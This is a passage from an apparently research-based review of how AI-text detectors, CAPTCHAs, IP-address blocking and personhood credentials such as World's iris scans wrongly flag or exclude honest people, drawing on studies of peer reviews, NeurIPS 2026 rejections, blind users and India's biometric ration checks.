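Much of the disagreement comes from the cut-off. A detector usually produces a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be for a text to count as AI-written. Park and colleagues converted all 13 detectors' scores to a 0-to-1 scale and used 0.5 as the cut-off for each, without adjusting any of them. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) tested three of the same detectors on peer reviews from 2017 or earlier, choosing each cut-off so that the detector flagged none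 of a separate set of human reviews.

| Detector | Non-native manuscripts flagged, fixed cut-off (Park and colleagues) | Human peer reviews flagged, adjusted cut-off (Saha and colleagues) | AI-written reviews caught, adjusted cut-off (Saha and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 99.8% | 0.0% | 46% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 0.2% | 72% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.0% | 22% |

The last column uses reviews that newer AI models wrote from simple instructions. A false positive rate near 100% is mostly a sign of a badly placed cut-off, and no sensible venue would use a detector at that setting. Binoculars had a false positive rate of 0.0% but missed nearly four out of five AI-written reviews. A venue can make almost any detector look fair by setting the cut-off so high that it rarely flags anything.

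The kind of text affects how often a detector flags it. At the same cut-off of 0.5, OpenAI's 2019 detector flagged 1.7% of all the Reddit posts in the first autism test, while what appears to be the same detector flagged 93% of Wordvice's documents. The two teams may have prepared the texts differently, but academic prose probably resembles what that detector classifies as machine writing much more than a personal story does.

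*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a study of more than five million web pages, found that detectors' error rates varied with the kind of text. An open version of Pangram had fewer false positives than Binoculars on government and university sites, but more on commercial ones. In languages other than English, Binoculars caught only 15% of AI text. The researchers therefore estimated separate error rates by language, text length and type of site, and allowed the rates to change from 2022 onwards. A detector has no single false positive rate, so a company's advertised figure may not hold for a venue's own authors.

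Detectors make more errors on short texts. In the Reddit data, they were less likely to flag longer posts, even after Chambers and Kelley had excluded posts under 1,000 characters. Chambers and Kelley also cite a report by the detection company Turnitin, which found significantly more false positives for non-native writers only in texts under 300 words. That would help explain the 2023 result, although Turnitin was reporting on its own product.

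Commercial products have mostly done better than open ones. On the old peer reviews, Pangram flagged none of the human texts and GPTZero flagged 1%, while both caught more than 95% of the reviews that AI had written from scratch. These figures may overstate the detectors' accuracy, because the reviews are public and either company could have trained its software on them. Paid detectors can also do badly, as Plagramme did on the TOEFL essays.

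### Text that AI only polished

The texts discussed so far were all written by people without AI. A detector can also flag a text whose ideas and draft are a person's own but whose grammar and wording an AI has corrected. That flag is correct if the venue bans all use of AI. If the venue allows polishing, as many conferences do for peer reviews, a writer who used AI only to correct his English can be flagged despite following the rules.

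Saha and colleagues asked several AI models to improve the grammar, flow and clarity of old human reviews while keeping the content. They discarded any result more than a quarter longer than the original. Pangram labelled 3.1% of the polished reviews "AI", and GPTZero labelled 3.4%. The researchers checked the misclassified reviews by hand and confirmed that the polishing had added no new technical content.

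The risk of being flagged varied a lot with the model that polished the review. Pangram flagged 0.5% of the reviews polished by GPT-5, but 5.3% of those polished by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.5% of those polished by the open-weight Qwen 3. GPTZero's rates ran from 1.3% for GPT-5 to 9.2% for Qwen 3. Two people who follow the same rule equally carefully can therefore face very different odds of a false accusation, and neither can know this in advance. Translating a review with AI was about as risky as polishing it, which matters to people who draft in their first language, but small corrections like Grammarly's did not carry a similar risk.

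The AI often added points of its own if the reviewer attached the paper, forgot to say that the content must stay the same, or gave a generous word limit. The reviewer may never have noticed these additions. Pangram labelled around 20% of such reviews "AI".

Counting "mixed" as a violation would flag far more people who only polish their reviews with AI. By subtraction from the paper's figures, GPTZero labelled about 86% of the polished reviews "mixed" and Pangram about 22%. Saha and colleagues counted "mixed" as innocent to get the 3% figures, but this lets through reviews that relied more heavily on AI. Neither product's categories match the rules' distinction between polishing and writing.

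Writers who try to avoid being flagged can end up flagged more often. Commercial tools known as humanizers paraphrase text to make it look human. When Saha and colleagues ran polished reviews through one, the share GPTZero flagged rose from 3.0% to 65.6%, while the share Pangram flagged rose only from 3.0% to 3.6%.

They conclude that venues can't currently enforce a rule that allows AI polishing but forbids more. At NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, a 3% error rate on more than 75,000 reviews would mean 2,250 wrongful accusations if every reviewer had used AI only to polish. They also doubt Pangram's widely reported claim that AI wrote 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026. Pangram labeled as "AI" over 90% of reviews that an AI had expanded from a person's own key points, so some of that 21% probably expressed a human reviewer's opinions.

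### From one passage to a whole paper

In 2026 NeurIPS used the AI-text detector Pangram to reject papers in its track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting experiments. The track required authors to write the papers themselves and allowed AI only for copy-editing or similar small changes. NeurIPS (2026) announced on its blog that it would reject 178 submissions (18.4%) without review. It asked for proof that another 123 (12.7%) had followed the policy.

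Pangram splits a document into windows, normally of 250 to 350 words, and flags a window if it puts the probability of AI text above 0.75. A paper's score is the percentage of its windows that are flagged. With normal windows, 28.2% of the submissions scored 100%. The chairs worried that a little AI text could get a whole window flagged, so they switched to windows of about 100 words. The share of papers scoring 90% or more then fell from 42.7% to 12.7%.

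A score of at least 90% was enough for rejection, and 77 papers were rejected this way. Another 79 scored at least 80% and had an author with several single-author submissions or another rejected paper. The remaining 22 scored at least 50%, and their authors had either said they used no AI or said nothing about it. Authors normally could not appeal these 178 rejections, but they could appeal if their paper scored between 80% and 90% without these extra circumstances.

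The single-author rule could affect independent researchers, who often have no co-authors, but it does not affect a newcomer who submits only one paper. The third rule is riskier for someone who used no AI but writes in a style that Pangram often flags, because truthfully declaring no AI use lowers their rejection threshold from 90% to 50%.

The chairs had good reasons to think that most of the flagged papers broke the rules. A year earlier, only 8.2% of the track's papers had scored 100% with normal windows. As a control, they ran Pangram on 159 papers from FAccT 2022, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing held before ChatGPT, and none reached 50%. But zero out of 159 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1.9%, which would be 18 of the 969 submissions. The control papers had also already passed peer review, so their authors were probably more experienced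 than first-time submitters to the track.

In a second, weaker check, the chairs had an AI proofread, copy-edit and otherwise rework ten 100-word passages from those older papers, and Pangram flagged none of the permitted uses. That result would be unsurprising even if the true error rate were 20%. The check also used GPT-5.5, and Saha and colleagues had found Pangram's lowest error rate on text polished by an earlier OpenAI model.

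Saha and colleagues warn against applying the 3% rate for polished reviews to these papers and concluding that about 3% of honest authors lost their place. Their reviews averaged about 350 words, so most fitted into a single window, while a paper has many windows and NeurIPS required at least half of them to be flagged.

Suppose an honest author polishes a whole paper of 20 windows, and each window has a 3% chance of being falsely flagged. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is 46%, and the chance of ten or more is less than one in a billion. A venue that acted on any flagged passage would therefore wrong nearly half of such authors, but it could avoid practically all of these errors by acting only when at least half the paper was flagged.

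But the errors may not be independent, because the whole paper is in one person's style. In the extreme case, Pangram would flag all or none of an author's polished windows, and 3% of polished papers would score 100% regardless of length. The real figure lies somewhere between this case and full independence, and the peer reviews don't show where.

In 2022, Pangram wrongly labelled 2.8% of the admissions essays "AI" or "mixed", and 11.9% of applicants had at least one such essay. With five essays each, about 13% of applicants would have had one if the errors were independent, compared with 2.8% if the same applicants had been flagged on every essay. The errors were therefore nearly independent from one essay to the next. This is only mildly reassuring for papers, because the essays answered different questions, whereas the windows of a paper share a topic and often a single round of polishing.

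Authors who could appeal had to provide an online version of the paper with its history, including a copy from before they used AI and one from just after. They also had to show that the AI had added no new substance. The deadline was 15 June, about two weeks after the announcement. Authors who write offline or save over the same file would have no such history, though the chairs said they might consider equivalent evidence. The chairs argued that authors should carry this burden because reviewers cannot tell responsible use of AI from irresponsible use.

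### Human readers as detectors

Many venues have no detection software and rely on a reader's impression, like the maintainers who close code that "looks AI". Isley and colleagues tested such impressions by giving five admissions officers 100 essays, of which GPTZero had labelled half human and half AI, and asking how likely it was that AI had written each one. The officers' ratings had an AUC of 0.70, which means they would rate an essay labelled AI as more likely to be AI-written than one labelled human about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

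The officers did better than chance but far worse than the commercial software. Of the essays they placed on the AI side of the scale, 67.8% were AI-written and the rest were human. These results imply that the officers suspected roughly a third of all the human essays, whereas GPTZero flagged only 0.1% to 0.3% of the essays in the older applications with high confidence. One of the five officers gave almost every essay the same rating, which suggests that some readers either can't tell the difference or don't try to.

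The officers also gave lower ratings to essays they suspected were written by AI. They rated each essay's quality on a six-point scale, and each step up the six-step suspicion scale went with a rating about 0.11 lower, after adjusting for measured quality and the applicant's background. The difference between "very likely human" and "very likely AI" is about half a point. Whether AI had actually written the essay made no detectable difference once the officers' suspicion was taken into account. An honest applicant who writes like a chatbot would therefore lose about as much as one who used a chatbot. Suspicion may not be the whole cause, because the officers may have noticed weaknesses that the quality measure missed.

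There is little good evidence about which writers people suspect of using AI. Chambers and Kelley cite a survey in which 10% of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for school work, with twice as many Black teenagers as white or Latino ones. The accusations are self-reported and may have started with detection software. Basu and colleagues mention other researchers' suggestion that readers suspect Asian and Hispanic writers more often, but add that those researchers had not tested it experimentally.

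People who have the most to gain from AI writing help may also be the most likely to come under suspicion. After ChatGPT came out, international applicants' essays improved in grammar, style and clarity about twice as much as domestic applicants' did. By 2025, 69.3% of international applicants had submitted at least one essay that GPTZero labelled "AI", compared with 38.6% of domestic applicants. The programme forbade AI help, but these figures show how many people find that it fixes a real difficulty with English, including people writing for venues that allow it.

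Isley and colleagues found that in 2023 and 2024, each AI-written essay was associated with a chance of admission about 1.5 percentage points lower, after adjusting for hundreds of facts about the applicant. The gap was about 2.6 points when they also adjusted for essay quality, which AI had improved. They cannot rule out that other differences between applicants who used AI and those who didn't explain the gap. But the programme ran no detectors and had no systematic way of finding or punishing AI use in those years, so the penalty probably came from readers' private suspicions, which applicants would have had no chance to answer.

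## User studies and traffic measurements of CAPTCHAs and bot blocking

CAPTCHAs and network blocks often act on the sign-up page, before detection software or suspicious readers have any work to judge, so a person they stop may never submit anything. Researchers have studied these checks by timing people as they solve puzzles and by examining the traffic websites receive.

### Distorted letters and noisy recordings

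For *How Good are Humans at Solving CAPTCHAs?* (2010), Bursztein, Bethard and colleagues collected puzzles from 21 widely used systems. Thirteen showed distorted text, and eight played letters, digits or words over noise. At least 1,100 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and a commercial puzzle-solving service together gave more than 318,000 answers.

Mechanical Turk workers took an average of 9.8 seconds to answer an image CAPTCHA and 28.4 seconds to answer an audio one. The researchers did not know the right answers, so they gave each CAPTCHA to three people and estimated accuracy from how often the answers matched. By this estimate, which they call optimistic, the workers solved 87% of the image CAPTCHAs and 52% of the audio ones. Around half of the workers gave up on the audio tasks, although the job paid.

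A wrong answer usually brings up another puzzle, so the researchers divided the time per attempt by the success rate to estimate how long a person should expect to spend. Google's audio puzzle took 35.2 seconds per attempt and had a success rate of 35%, which gives about 100 seconds. This estimate assumes that everyone has the same chance on every attempt. The success rate would be about the same if a third of people always succeeded and the other two thirds never got in.

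eBay reported that its users correctly answered 98.5% of nearly 14 million puzzles during one week in 2009, compared with an estimated 93% for eBay's images in the study. Bursztein and colleagues think the gap arose because eBay's users could ask for a new puzzle if the first looked too hard. eBay's figure also leaves out anyone who closed the page without answering.

Non-native English speakers were slower, especially when the puzzle used English words. They took 12.8 seconds on average to solve an image of two scanned words, while native speakers took 9.4 seconds. When a recording spelled out an English word, non-native speakers took 18.4 seconds and solved 65% of the puzzles, while native speakers took 11.7 seconds and solved 73%. The two groups were about equally accurate on most images, so language mainly slowed people down. But Tamil speakers made up 40% of the workers, and most workers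 had degrees, so the study provides little evidence about people who rarely use the Latin alphabet.

Puzzles in a person's own language can also be too hard. In the user test for *A Usable and Secure Bengali CAPTCHA* (2026), people solved 56% to 90% of the puzzles, depending on which of six versions they saw.

### Blind users

Audio puzzles exist mainly for people who cannot see the images. *Evaluating Existing Audio CAPTCHAs and an Interface Optimized for Non-Visual Use* (Bigham and Cavender, 2009) tested ten kinds of audio CAPTCHA from websites such as Google, Facebook and PayPal with 89 blind and 73 sighted remote participants.

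| Participants and puzzle | Solved on the first try | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted people, visual puzzles | nearly 80% | 9.9 seconds |
| Sighted people, audio puzzles | 39% | 22.8 seconds |
| Blind people, audio puzzles | 43% | 50.9 seconds |

Sighted people did no better on the audio puzzles, but they could use the images instead. Second and third attempts rarely helped, so dividing the time by the success rate probably understates how hard the audio puzzles were. None of the 15 blind high-school students in one introductory programming class could solve the audio puzzle that the course required.

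Much of the difficulty blind people had with audio CAPTCHAs came from the web page. They had to press a play button and then find the answer box with a screen reader, which talked over the recording. Bigham and Cavender put the playback controls into the answer box, so that one key paused the recording and another rewound it by a second. Blind people's success rate on the first try rose from 42.9% to 68.5% with the same recordings. Websites could therefore have let in many more blind people without making the puzzles easier for bots, although nearly a third of first attempts still failed.

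Better audio CAPTCHAs are another possible remedy. In *Blind and Human*, Fanelle, Karimi and colleagues tested four new designs with 67 visually impaired people, mostly from the United States and India. Only 33 finished all three sessions. People drop out of studies for many reasons, but the results may easily miss those who found the puzzles hardest.

Audio puzzles do not help people who are both deaf and blind. *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2021), a draft note from the web standards organisation W3C, notes that puzzles can also exclude people with dyslexia, learning disabilities and anxiety disorders. W3C's accessibility guidelines still permit CAPTCHAs if the website offers versions for different senses.

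Under a newer W3C rule, explained in *Understanding SC 3.3.8 Accessible Authentication (Minimum) (Level AA)*, a website may not make people solve, remember or copy out something to log in unless it offers another way or some help. Typing out a recording does not count as another way. The rule exempts puzzles that only ask people to recognise objects, such as pictures of cars. It also covers only people who already have an account, so a website can comply while making every new user solve a puzzle to sign up.

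### Newer puzzles and the people who quit

In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) checked which CAPTCHAs 200 popular websites used. They paid 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers to solve ten each and compared the results with published figures for bots.

| Puzzle | Human time | Human accuracy | Best published bot accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 9–15 seconds | 50–84% | 99.8% |
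| Image selection (Google's reCAPTCHA) | 15–26 seconds | 81% | 85% |
| Image selection (hCaptcha) | 18–32 seconds | 71–81% | 98% |
| Sliding a piece into place (Geetest) | 28–30 seconds | not available | 96% |

The figures for distorted text are too low because the researchers again measured agreement between people and counted differences in capitalization as disagreements. When they ignored capitalization, average agreement rose from 65% to 85%.

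Solving time rose by about 0.09 seconds for each year of age, so a 70-year-old would need about 4.5 seconds longer than a 20-year-old. That is a small burden, but few older people took part, and those who did were comfortable enough online to earn money there.

Half of the workers thought they were testing account-creation forms and met a puzzle after filling in each one. They took about 27% longer on average to solve the puzzles than workers who knew the study was about CAPTCHAs. A laboratory test that asks people to concentrate on puzzles may therefore underestimate how long they take on a real sign-up page.

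Some workers had left partway through, so a follow-up study measured how many quit. Of the 574 people who started, 174 (30%) quit. Those creating accounts were 120% more likely to quit than those who had signed up to solve puzzles. Doubling the pay halved the quitting rate in the account-creation version but raised it by half in the puzzle-solving version, which suggests that the results for individual groups are unreliable.

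This is some of the most direct evidence of deterrence, but the 30% figure does not estimate how many newcomers a venue loses. The workers were giving up less than a few dollars, whereas somebody with a finished paper or a bug to report has more reason to continue. Every group had to solve CAPTCHAs, so we cannot tell whether people quit because they disliked the puzzles or because they were bored with the job.

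### AI can solve most of them

Current AI systems can solve many kinds of CAPTCHA about as accurately as people, according to *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026). In the paper's own comparison, people and AI agents did equally well on two common kinds of image puzzle.

CAPTCHAs now burden mainly people. They probably still stop the simplest bots, but they barely hinder a spammer with a capable AI system and may shut a blind person out altogether. In Spence's terms, a puzzle like this sorts users in the wrong direction, because software solves it easily and some honest people can't solve it at all.

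*Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) presents 27 kinds of harder puzzles meant to defeat AI agents, including jigsaws and tasks with three-dimensional views. People with a background in computer science solved 98.8% of them on the first try, taking 31 seconds on average and about two minutes on the slowest kind. Eight people without that background solved only 85.2%, failing about one puzzle in seven rather than one in 80. Eight people are too few for a precise estimate, but the gap suggests that designers who test puzzles only on technical colleagues can miss how often other people fail.

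### From puzzles to background checks

Companies have also tried to do without puzzles by judging how a visitor behaves. In the 2026 comparison, people and AI agents both solved the same puzzles but clicked through them in measurably different ways. A website can use differences like these without setting a puzzle.

In a 2023 count cited by Searles and colleagues, 97.3% of the 15.2 million websites with a CAPTCHA used Google's reCAPTCHA. In version 2, a person ticks a box labelled "I'm not a robot", and the software examines signals such as mouse movements, cookies and browser settings. People who look suspicious get an image puzzle. Version 3, released in 2018, shows no puzzle. It gives the website a score for each visitor, and the website decides what to do with doubtful ones.

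Background scoring spares most people an image puzzle. For *Dazed & Confused* (2023), Searles, Prapty and Tsudik added reCAPTCHA version 2 to a university computing school's pages for creating accounts and recovering passwords, and observed 3,625 people over 13 months. The users did not know about the study, and nearly all were students. About 80% of sessions required only ticking a checkbox, which took 1.85 seconds on average, compared with 10.3 seconds when an image puzzle followed. Google recorded 19 failed sessions out of 9,538.

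First-year students seem to have got image puzzles in about 38% of sessions, compared with 13% for final-year students. The researchers could not see who got a puzzle, so they assumed that the slowest fifth of sessions included one. Some first-year students may just have been slow to tick the box. If the difference is real, the check was harder on people new to the website, though the reason is unclear from the study.

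Even this study provides little evidence about people who give up. Google counted 369 more sessions than the university received, about 4%, and the researchers attributed the difference to incomplete sessions and errors. But these students needed the account for their courses, so few would have given up. The researchers asked Google for data on a wider range of users, and its lawyers refused.

Scoring can single out people who use privacy tools or assistive technology. W3C warned in a 2021 note that blocking cookies, browsing in private mode, or navigating by keyboard, as many blind people do, could trigger the traditional puzzle. reCAPTCHA also sometimes withheld the audio version, with a message that the user's computer or network might be sending automated queries. A blind person flagged this way would lose the only version she could attempt.

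Another approach is to check the device. In device attestation, a phone or security key uses a secret code from its manufacturer to sign a message, and the website checks the signature against a list of manufacturers it trusts. W3C welcomed a 2021 proposal of this kind by Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, because people could choose a device that suited their disability. People also don't have to reveal who they are, but they need a device from a trusted manufacturer, and a spammer with money can buy several. Proof of personhood, which is meant to count people instead of devices, is one proposed successor to CAPTCHAs.

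Google is testing a check in which the visitor uses a phone to scan a QR code on the website. According to Android Authority's *Google's next-gen reCAPTCHA system could spell trouble for de-Googled phones* (2026), Android phones need a recent version of Play Services, Google's background software. Some people remove this software or buy phones without it, often for privacy, and their phones fail the check by default. According to Google, iPhones need iOS 15 or later, and those on versions 15.0 to 16.4 also need a separate app. PiunikaWeb (2026) found an archived help page from October 2025 that already listed the Play Services requirement, months before the coverage of May 2026.

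Google describes the check as experimental and offers visual and audio puzzles as alternatives, so people without a suitable phone are not locked out altogether. A sighted person with an old phone is somewhat inconvenienced, but a blind person without Google's software has to go back to the audio puzzles that the check was supposed to replace.

Another background check makes the visitor's browser do a calculation that uses up a spammer's computing time. W3C notes that this creates no direct barrier for disabled people but may slow down older devices. Douceur's objection to computing puzzles applies here too.

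### Many people behind one internet address

Websites also block or slow visitors by internet address, which affects people who share one. IPv4, the older and still common type of address, provides only about 4.3 billion. Organisations in North America and Europe received the largest allocations decades ago, before most people elsewhere were online, so internet providers in many countries have more customers than addresses.

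Internet providers use carrier-grade address sharing to work around a shortage of public addresses. A home router already lets a family's devices share one address. The provider adds a second layer, using its own equipment to give hundreds or thousands of customers the same public address and track which replies belong to which customer. The customers don't choose this and usually don't know about it. To a website, all of their traffic appears to come from one address.

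If a forum blocks any address that sends spam, and one of 300 households sharing an address runs a spam bot, the other 299 lose access too. A rate limit can also block requests when nobody is sending spam. If the forum allows 60 requests a minute from each address, and 20 of those households each load five pages a minute, it will refuse 40 of their 100 requests.

In October 2025, Cloudflare researchers Giotsas and Fayed reported in *One IP address, many users* that websites using Cloudflare's tools limited the traffic of shared addresses three times as often as that of unshared ones. Yet Cloudflare's software classed a smaller share of requests from shared addresses as bot traffic, on average 7% against 13.1%. The medians were almost the same (4.8% and 4.7%). Some unshared addresses send only bot traffic, which raises their average, while a shared address mixes a few bots with many people.

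The volume of traffic probably explains much of this. Giotsas, Fayed and colleagues found in *An Internet-wide view of large-scale IP Sharing* that shared addresses send 16 times as many requests as unshared ones. If the average bot rates hold for the whole volume, blocking a typical shared address stops about eight times as much bot traffic as blocking an unshared one, but about 17 times as much human traffic. A website operator who counts only bad requests would have good reason to block the shared address and would not notice the people this shuts out.

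People in poorer countries are the most exposed. The proportion of IP addresses that are shared is highest in much of Africa and in Central and Southeast Asia, although Brazil, India and the United States have the most shared addresses in total. Each shared address in Africa also seems to serve more people than elsewhere. Mobile networks often share addresses, so people who connect only by phone are more likely to be affected.

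The threefold difference is an imperfect measure of exclusion. It counts addresses, not people, and the logs do not show why a website set its limit or whether the people affected waited a minute or gave up. The bot rates come from Cloudflare's own scores, so if its software mistakes some people for bots, the comparison has the same error. Cloudflare also sells the filtering, and it attributes the difference to its customers' rules, not to its own bot detection. But Ofcom, the British telecommunications regulator, had already warned in 2015 that blocking a shared address could affect a provider's entire customer base, a warning that Giotsas and Fayed quote.

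The researchers propose detecting shared addresses and adjusting the filters for them, for example by allowing more requests from an address that serves hundreds of people. They trained software to recognise such addresses by the variety of their traffic, since many households together use more kinds of device and visit more websites than one bot does. It classified 98% of test addresses correctly. Moving to IPv6, a newer system with far more addresses, would remove the need to share, but the switch has been slow.

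The fix helps only if websites change their rules, and it leaves out people who share an address by choice. Giotsas and Fayed separate address sharing by carriers from virtual private networks (VPNs), which spammers often abuse and which send many users' traffic through a few addresses. Honest people also use VPNs to protect their privacy or get around censorship, and a filter adjusted this way could still treat them as suspects.

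## Field trials and audits of identity checks and proof of personhood

Most evidence on whom proof of personhood shuts out comes from outside the venues: surveys of who holds identity documents, a welfare trial in India, regulators' rulings on iris scans, and an audit of a small cryptocurrency network.

### How a personhood credential works

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, describe a digital certificate showing only that an issuer, such as a government, believes the holder is a real person who has not already received a credential from that issuer.

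To enrol, an applicant gives the issuer evidence that depends on the offline world, such as a passport or an in-person visit, because AI systems cannot convincingly pass as people there. The issuer checks whether the applicant already has a credential. If not, in a typical design, the applicant's phone stores a secret number and the issuer adds a matching entry to its list.

When a person signs up to a forum, the phone combines the secret with the forum's name to produce a pseudonym. It also sends a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces the forum that the secret matches an entry on the list without revealing which one. A person always gets the same pseudonym on a given forum, so the forum can refuse a second account. The person gets a different pseudonym on another site, and the two sites cannot link the pseudonyms even with the issuer's help. Friedman and Resnick's carbon-paper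 envelope served a similar purpose.

Adler and colleagues want credentials to expire or require regular renewal, so that a stolen or sold one does not work forever. A site may also allow each person more than one account, for example three that nobody can link to each other.

### The case for credentials

Adler and colleagues argue that the alternatives to personhood credentials become less effective as AI improves. Besides the weaknesses of CAPTCHAs and fees, they point out that phone numbers and email addresses are easy to collect in bulk. AI can fake a selfie with a driving licence, and a genuine one gives a website much more information than it needs. Without a better option, institutions overwhelmed by fake accounts may start demanding everybody's legal identity. If Adler and colleagues are right, the realistic alternative to a credential is a passport upload, which is less private.

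Submission caps work only if each author has one account, which personhood credentials would also help ensure. A preprint server could apply its cap to each pseudonym without learning anyone's name. The cap would not affect a newcomer with one paper, who would not need a sponsor either. The credential would limit how much each person submits but would not improve quality, because it does not show who wrote a paper and a person can still hand an account to an AI agent.

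Credentials that limit each person to one account would make bans harder to evade, which helps venues but makes mistaken bans more harmful. If a detector wrongly flags an honest writer today, the writer can often open a new account. With credentials, the writer would stay banned until the venue lifted the ban. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that stricter enforcement could also penalize people who broke a rule by accident, and ask sites to make their rules easy to find. A venue that bans people after a single flag would need a working appeal process before adopting credentials.

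The paper warns that if sites restrict services to holders of personhood credentials (PHCs), "some groups of individuals without PHCs may be systematically excluded". Refugees may struggle to get or keep a credential, and older people may find repeated authentication tiring. The paper recommends fallback procedures for people whose citizenship or residence changes, and suggests that credentials will exclude fewer people if sites require them only for optional extras.

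The paper also argues that credentials could widen access for some people, because billions have no digital identity that works online and some of them might find a credential easier to get. Without any way to prove that they are human, strangers may face growing distrust, and this too could hurt some groups more than others. Two of the three corresponding authors listed OpenAI as an affiliation and one listed Microsoft, and both companies build the kind of AI that creates the problem. The paper does not recommend any particular system.

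How many people a credential excludes depends mostly on how people enrol. An issuer can ask for a government document, scan the applicant's body, rely on existing members to vouch for the applicant, or require everyone to attend at the same time.

### People without documents

More than 800 million people have no official proof of identity, according to the World Bank's *Global progress in identification*, down from 850 million in 2021 and just over a billion in 2017. More than half are children whose births were never registered. That leaves roughly 400 million adults, who are more likely than children to write papers and public comments.

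In most regions nearly every adult has an ID, but in Sub-Saharan Africa only about 80% do, and in nine countries there the share is below 70%. In 12 developing economies women are less likely than men to have an ID, with a gap of up to 20 percentage points in Niger. Poorer, rural and less educated people are also less likely to have one.

People without an ID often lack a phone number too. About 41% of adults without an ID say they cannot buy a SIM card. A website that offers text-message verification as an easier alternative to a passport will therefore still exclude many of them.

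For websites, the more relevant figure may be the 2.9 billion people who in 2024 had no access to a digital ID for online transactions. Even where such IDs exist, only about 32% of adults in the surveyed countries said they owned one, and 23% had used one. Ownership ranged from 5% in Bolivia to 81% in Turkey. If an issuer accepted only digital IDs, most adults in many of these countries could not enrol today, although some could apply for a digital ID.

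The World Bank's figures leave out some of the people whom a document check refuses. The student from the first section may have a national identity card, and so count as having ID, while the website accepts only passports.

### Stricter identity checks for Indian food rations

People can lose something they are entitled to when identity checks get stricter. In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) studied reforms that added biometric checks to India's largest social protection programme, which provides subsidised food. Biometric checks compare a physical trait, such as a fingerprint, with a stored record.

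The study combined randomised experiments, in which chance decides who faces a new rule, with natural experiments, which use rule changes the researchers did not assign. Without randomisation, officials might introduce a new system first in places that are already well run, which would make the system look better than it is.

The checks reduced corruption, which was one of the government's aims, but 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their benefits at some point during the reforms. This figure can include people who later regained access, so it doesn't separate lasting refusals from delays. Even a short interruption is serious for a family that relies on cheap food.

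The size of this loss does not apply to websites. People who depend on rations have a strong reason to return and resolve a failed check, whereas someone reporting a bug may just close the page. A website with an equally difficult check would probably lose a larger share of its honest users, though each would lose much less. The fall in corruption applies even less well, since stopping theft from a food programme is a different task from stopping outsiders from opening fake accounts.

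The Indian evidence is useful to venues mainly because it shows that a check can reduce abuse while excluding many honest people. Researchers could see the exclusion because a welfare programme has a list of who is entitled to benefits, so they could look for people who stopped receiving them. A forum can't be studied this way because it has no list of the people who would have posted.

A venue could copy part of the method by asking a random half of its new visitors for a credential. Moderators could then read a sample of first posts from both halves and compare the number of genuine ones to see whether the request deters genuine posters.

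### Where people can get an iris scan

World, formerly Worldcoin, is a biometric identity project from the company Tools for Humanity, co-founded by Sam Altman, who also runs OpenAI. Its scanner, a metal sphere called the Orb, photographs a person's face and irises. If the system finds that the person has not enrolled before, they get a World ID on their phone.

A newcomer without a passport can in principle enrol this way, but has to visit an Orb in person. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site relaying Business Insider, reported that almost 18 million people had done so by April 2026, less than 2% of the billion the company aimed for. That is about one person in 450 worldwide, so a venue that accepted only World ID would exclude nearly everyone at that level of enrolment.

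Orbs are scarce and mostly in cities. Solon (2025) reported that 1,500 were in circulation in June 2025 and that the company planned to ship 12,000 more within a year. TechSpot reported that they first appeared in the United States in six cities, including Atlanta and San Francisco. Biometric Update, a trade news site, quotes the company's plan to "build density in a few cities first", so a student in a small town may have to travel for a day to reach one.

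The newest Orb locations are offices. In October 2026, World made an identity check for Zoom calls available to business customers, and *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes Before Your Next Zoom Call* (Torpey, 2026) reports that World offers to install Orbs at employers' premises. This is convenient for employees of the financial firms that have signed up, but it doesn't help people without institutional backing.

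Several authorities have also stopped or restricted the scans. Torpey lists rulings in Hong Kong, Kenya and the Philippines. *Colombia Confirms the Permanent Shutdown of Worldcoin's Iris-Scanning Operation* (Moss, 2026) and *Thailand bans World iris scans, orders company to delete data* (The Record) describe two more cases. The Spanish data protection agency, AEPD (2026), issued a warning before World's planned return to Spain.

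| Place | What the authority did | Main objection | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | Ordered an end to scanning, May 2024 | "Unnecessary and excessive" collection of images | Torpey |
| Kenya | Ordered deletion of biometric data, May 2025 | Tokens had induced people to consent | Torpey |
| Philippines | Issued a cease-and-desist order, October 2025 | Token payments were "undue influence" | Torpey |
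| Colombia | Closed the operation for good, final in June 2026 | Payment for consent, unclear purposes, poor security | Moss |
| Thailand | Blocked scans for cryptocurrency and ordered deletion of 1.2 million scans | Breach of the data protection law | The Record |
| Spain | Issued a preventive warning, February 2026 | Possible breaches of European data protection law | AEPD |

The Record also lists Brazil and Indonesia among the countries with bans. World postponed its Spanish relaunch after the warning, according to MLex's *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says* (2026). Restrictions keep changing, and Adler and colleagues noted in 2024 that governments had already lifted some earlier ones.

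These rulings protect people whom the company may have exploited, since most of the rulings concern poor consent to the sale of sensitive data. They also remove one way to enroll. Regulators and World can ignore this as long as few venues require a World ID. If many did, a person in Colombia would have to travel abroad to enroll before joining them.

Biometric uniqueness checks can also fail people who do reach a scanner. Some have eye conditions or injuries that make it hard to capture a usable image. The software may mistake others for someone already enrolled, and this risk grows with the size of the system because it compares each applicant with everyone on record.

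If each comparison has a one-in-a-billion chance of a false match and the errors are independent, a new applicant has about a 1.8% chance (1 − e^(−0.018)) of being wrongly refused when 18 million people are on record, and a 63% chance when a billion are. The error rate is invented, and a real operator could require a closer match, which would let more people enrol twice. But most of the risk of wrongful refusal falls on the people who enrol last.

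### Vouching and attending at the same time

Vouching requires no documents or scanners, but it shuts out people who don't know any members, like the independent researcher. Some personhood systems have had members check each other on video calls, which AI-generated faces now make less reliable.

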